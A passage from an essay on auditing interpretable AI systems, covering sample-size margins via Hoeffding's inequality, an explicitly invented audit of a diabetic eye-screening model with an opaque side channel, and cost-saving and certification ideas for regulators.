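NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) offers a four-stage method for designing a test programme around an organisation's own goals. It applies to any type of AI. NIST is also planning a separate testing standard, which will be a general framework too and won't focus on specific methods. An organisation could include a side-channel test under either, but only if it knew it needed one.

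*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) would require auditors to state what an explanation method can and cannot show, and to support any claimed cause of a weakness with test evidence. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) argues that an explanation of a public decision must be more than interpretable, because people need to be able to inspect and contest its legal basis.

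*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* takes the strongest position in favour of testing. It proposes that experts certify how well an opaque system performs instead of trying to explain it, so that people can rely on it as patients rely on prescribed drugs, without knowing how it works. Its plan includes standard test protocols for each field, expert review panels and records of accuracy in different settings. These measures would suit interpretable systems just as well, but the paper covers only post-hoc explanations and explicitly excludes models that are interpretable by design. Certifying performance alone would also not be enough for those models, because buyers are paying for the explanation too.

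### How many cases an audit needs

Many audit results are percentages, such as the share of patients a model diagnoses correctly or the share of answers that stay the same without a side channel. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a figure is likely to be from the truth. With n independent cases, the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% gives the margin at 95% confidence:

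ε = √(ln 40 / 2n)

| Cases | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 200 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 |
| 4,600 | 2.0 |
| 18,400 | 1.0 |

Debot and Marra give a range of 58% to 62% for a score of 60% on 1,000 cases, which is too narrow. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality supports only 55.7% to 64.3%. For a margin of two points, it guarantees just 10% confidence. The inequality is cautious because it holds whatever the true percentage is, but even the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about three points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

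Each group needs enough cases of its own. An audit of 5,000 people that includes only 200 from a minority has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points for that minority. Checking many groups also increases the chance that at least one result is misleading. To be 95% confident in the results for ten groups at once, with a margin of 4.3 points, an auditor needs about 1,600 cases in each group, compared with 1,000 when checking a single group.

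### A worked audit

The following example and its results are invented. A regional health service wants to buy a model that examines photographs of the back of the eye and decides which patients with diabetes should see a specialist. The model scores eight signs of disease, such as small haemorrhages, and adds up the weighted scores. A side channel of 32 unnamed values also contributes to the total.

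The maker calls the model interpretable by design. It states in writing that at least 95% of referrals, and 95% of decisions not to refer, would stay the same without the side channel, and that correcting the signs makes the model more accurate.

The auditors set their pass marks and then test a fixed copy of the model on 5,000 patients from clinics that supplied no training data. Specialists who have not seen the model's answers judge that 1,000 of these patients need a referral. Figures in brackets show the unfavourable end of the 95% margin, which must meet the pass mark.

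| Test | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients needing referral whom the model refers | At least 80% | 92% (87.7%) | Pass |
| The same, for 250 patients at clinics with older cameras | At least 80% | 82% (73.4%) | Fail |
| Other patients whom the model refers | At most 15% | 10% (12.1%) | Pass |
| Referrals that stay the same without the side channel | At least 95% | 70.5% (66.7%) | Fail |
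| Decisions not to refer that stay the same | At least 95% | 98.6% (96.4%) | Pass |
| Advantage over guessing lost after retraining with scrambled signs and no side channel | At least half | 70% (AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.62) | Pass |
| Errors that correcting one or two signs fixes, compared with errors it causes | At least 2 to 1 | 27 to 12 | Pass |
| Photographs in which a slight change makes the display show an absent sign but leaves the answer alone | At most 10 of 200 | 6 | Pass |
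| Planted errors that screening nurses catch | At least 70% | 58% | Fail |

The auditors score referrals and non-referrals separately because the overall figure hides the problem by sounding close to the maker's claim: 91% of all answers stay the same when the side channel is switched off. The model refers only 1,320 of the 5,000 patients, so it would still score 74% if it referred nobody without the side channel.

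The failures at the older clinics and in the side-channel test have a common cause, which nobody could have found by reading the weights for the eight signs. The model misses 45 patients at the clinics with older cameras, but it refers 30 of them when the auditors switch off the side channel. The auditors suspect that the unnamed values respond to the type of camera, so they photograph 100 patients with both types. The model's answer changes with the camera for 22 patients when the side channel is on, but for only four when it is off.

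In the user trial, 60 nurses each review 40 photographs, and the auditors plant a wrong answer for eight of them. Half of the nurses see the eight signs and half see only the model's answer. Those who see the signs catch 139 of 240 errors, and the others catch 151. This difference is too small to show that the signs did harm. But the nurses who see the signs catch 100 of the 120 errors with a false sign and only 39 of the 120 with correct signs and a wrong referral. The display helps them catch errors in the signs but does little to help them catch errors in the referral alone. The auditors then ask 30 new nurses to record their own opinion before seeing the model's. With new photographs, these nurses catch 178 of 240 errors, or 74%, which is enough to pass.

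Finally, a consultant reads the eight weights and objects to the one that lowers a patient's score for scars from earlier laser treatment. The weight is probably negative because treated patients in the training data already had a specialist and did not need a referral. A patient who has just moved to the region might not have a specialist. Only 12 of the 5,000 test patients have such scars, so the outcome tests could not have revealed this problem.

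The auditors reject the model as sold. The maker could correct the weight for scars, withdraw its claim about the side channel and sell the model as a partly opaque system for clinics with newer cameras. Or it could retrain the model to depend less on the side channel. The auditors would then repeat the tests on new patients, since the maker could have tuned the model to do well on the first 5,000. If the model passes, the consultant will review the weights again after a year, or sooner if a clinic changes its cameras.

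### Simple rules and small budgets

Most simple rules would get a less elaborate audit, because simpler systems need fewer tests of structure. For the Broward County rule list, an auditor can run all 18 possible cases and confirm that the software follows the printed rule. The outcome tests would be as large as those for a more complex system.

Cost is a more serious objection. Amsterdam spent about €500,000 testing one model, which a small town could not afford. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that even documentation takes time and money, usually in proportion to how thorough it is, although it can save work later.

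But finding a common fault takes far fewer cases than proving that a system is accurate. The diabetes omission in Arkansas hurt an estimated 19% of the people on the programme. Working out 15 randomly chosen cases by hand would have had a 96% chance of including at least one affected person (1 − 0.81¹⁵). A fault that affects 1% of people takes about 300 cases to find with similar confidence. A small agency that can't check thousands of cases should still check a few dozen and report the wide margin of error.

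Buyers of the same version can also share the results of one independent set of structure tests, which the maker can pay for. Each buyer then needs only a local sample of outcomes, a trial with its own staff and a named reader. The side-channel test is particularly cheap because it compares the model's answers with each other, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

Goyal and colleagues found that auditors can sometimes make up for limited access to a model with more data or computing power. This could help a small organization check for unfair treatment when its supplier refuses full access, but it would help less with detecting manipulation.

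### A discount that systems earn

Makers of readable systems could object that holding readable and opaque systems to the same outcome tests removes a reward for building readable ones. The full set of requirements might even penalise these makers, since their systems would also face tests of their structure and display. A maker could avoid the extra tests by no longer calling its system interpretable, or by building an opaque one.

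Regulators could require less auditing of systems that pass the structure tests. If a scorecard's printed rule reproduces every output of its software, an auditor doesn't need to search for hidden behaviour. When the owner changes one weight, the auditor can calculate exactly whose scores will change and retest only those cases. Regulators could also allow longer intervals between full audits. These concessions aren't safe for opaque systems, or for systems that are advertised as interpretable but aren't.

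Passing structure tests would give auditors evidence for being less suspicious of a system, which the label "interpretable" does not. Auditors could then reduce some of their checks, but they should keep outcome tests and monitoring in full, because a system that follows its stated rule perfectly can still follow a bad rule. They should also restore the other checks when the model changes in a way that could affect the structure tests.

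Makers would then have a reason to design systems that pass, for example by training them to depend less on side channels. Because a model can pass one structure test and fail another, it should have to pass every test that applies to its design to get the discount.

Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and a certificate of interpretability could do the same. Auditors can reduce this risk by keeping their test cases and replacement concepts secret and changing them between audits. They should also publish the score on each test, so buyers can see whether a model passed easily or only just.
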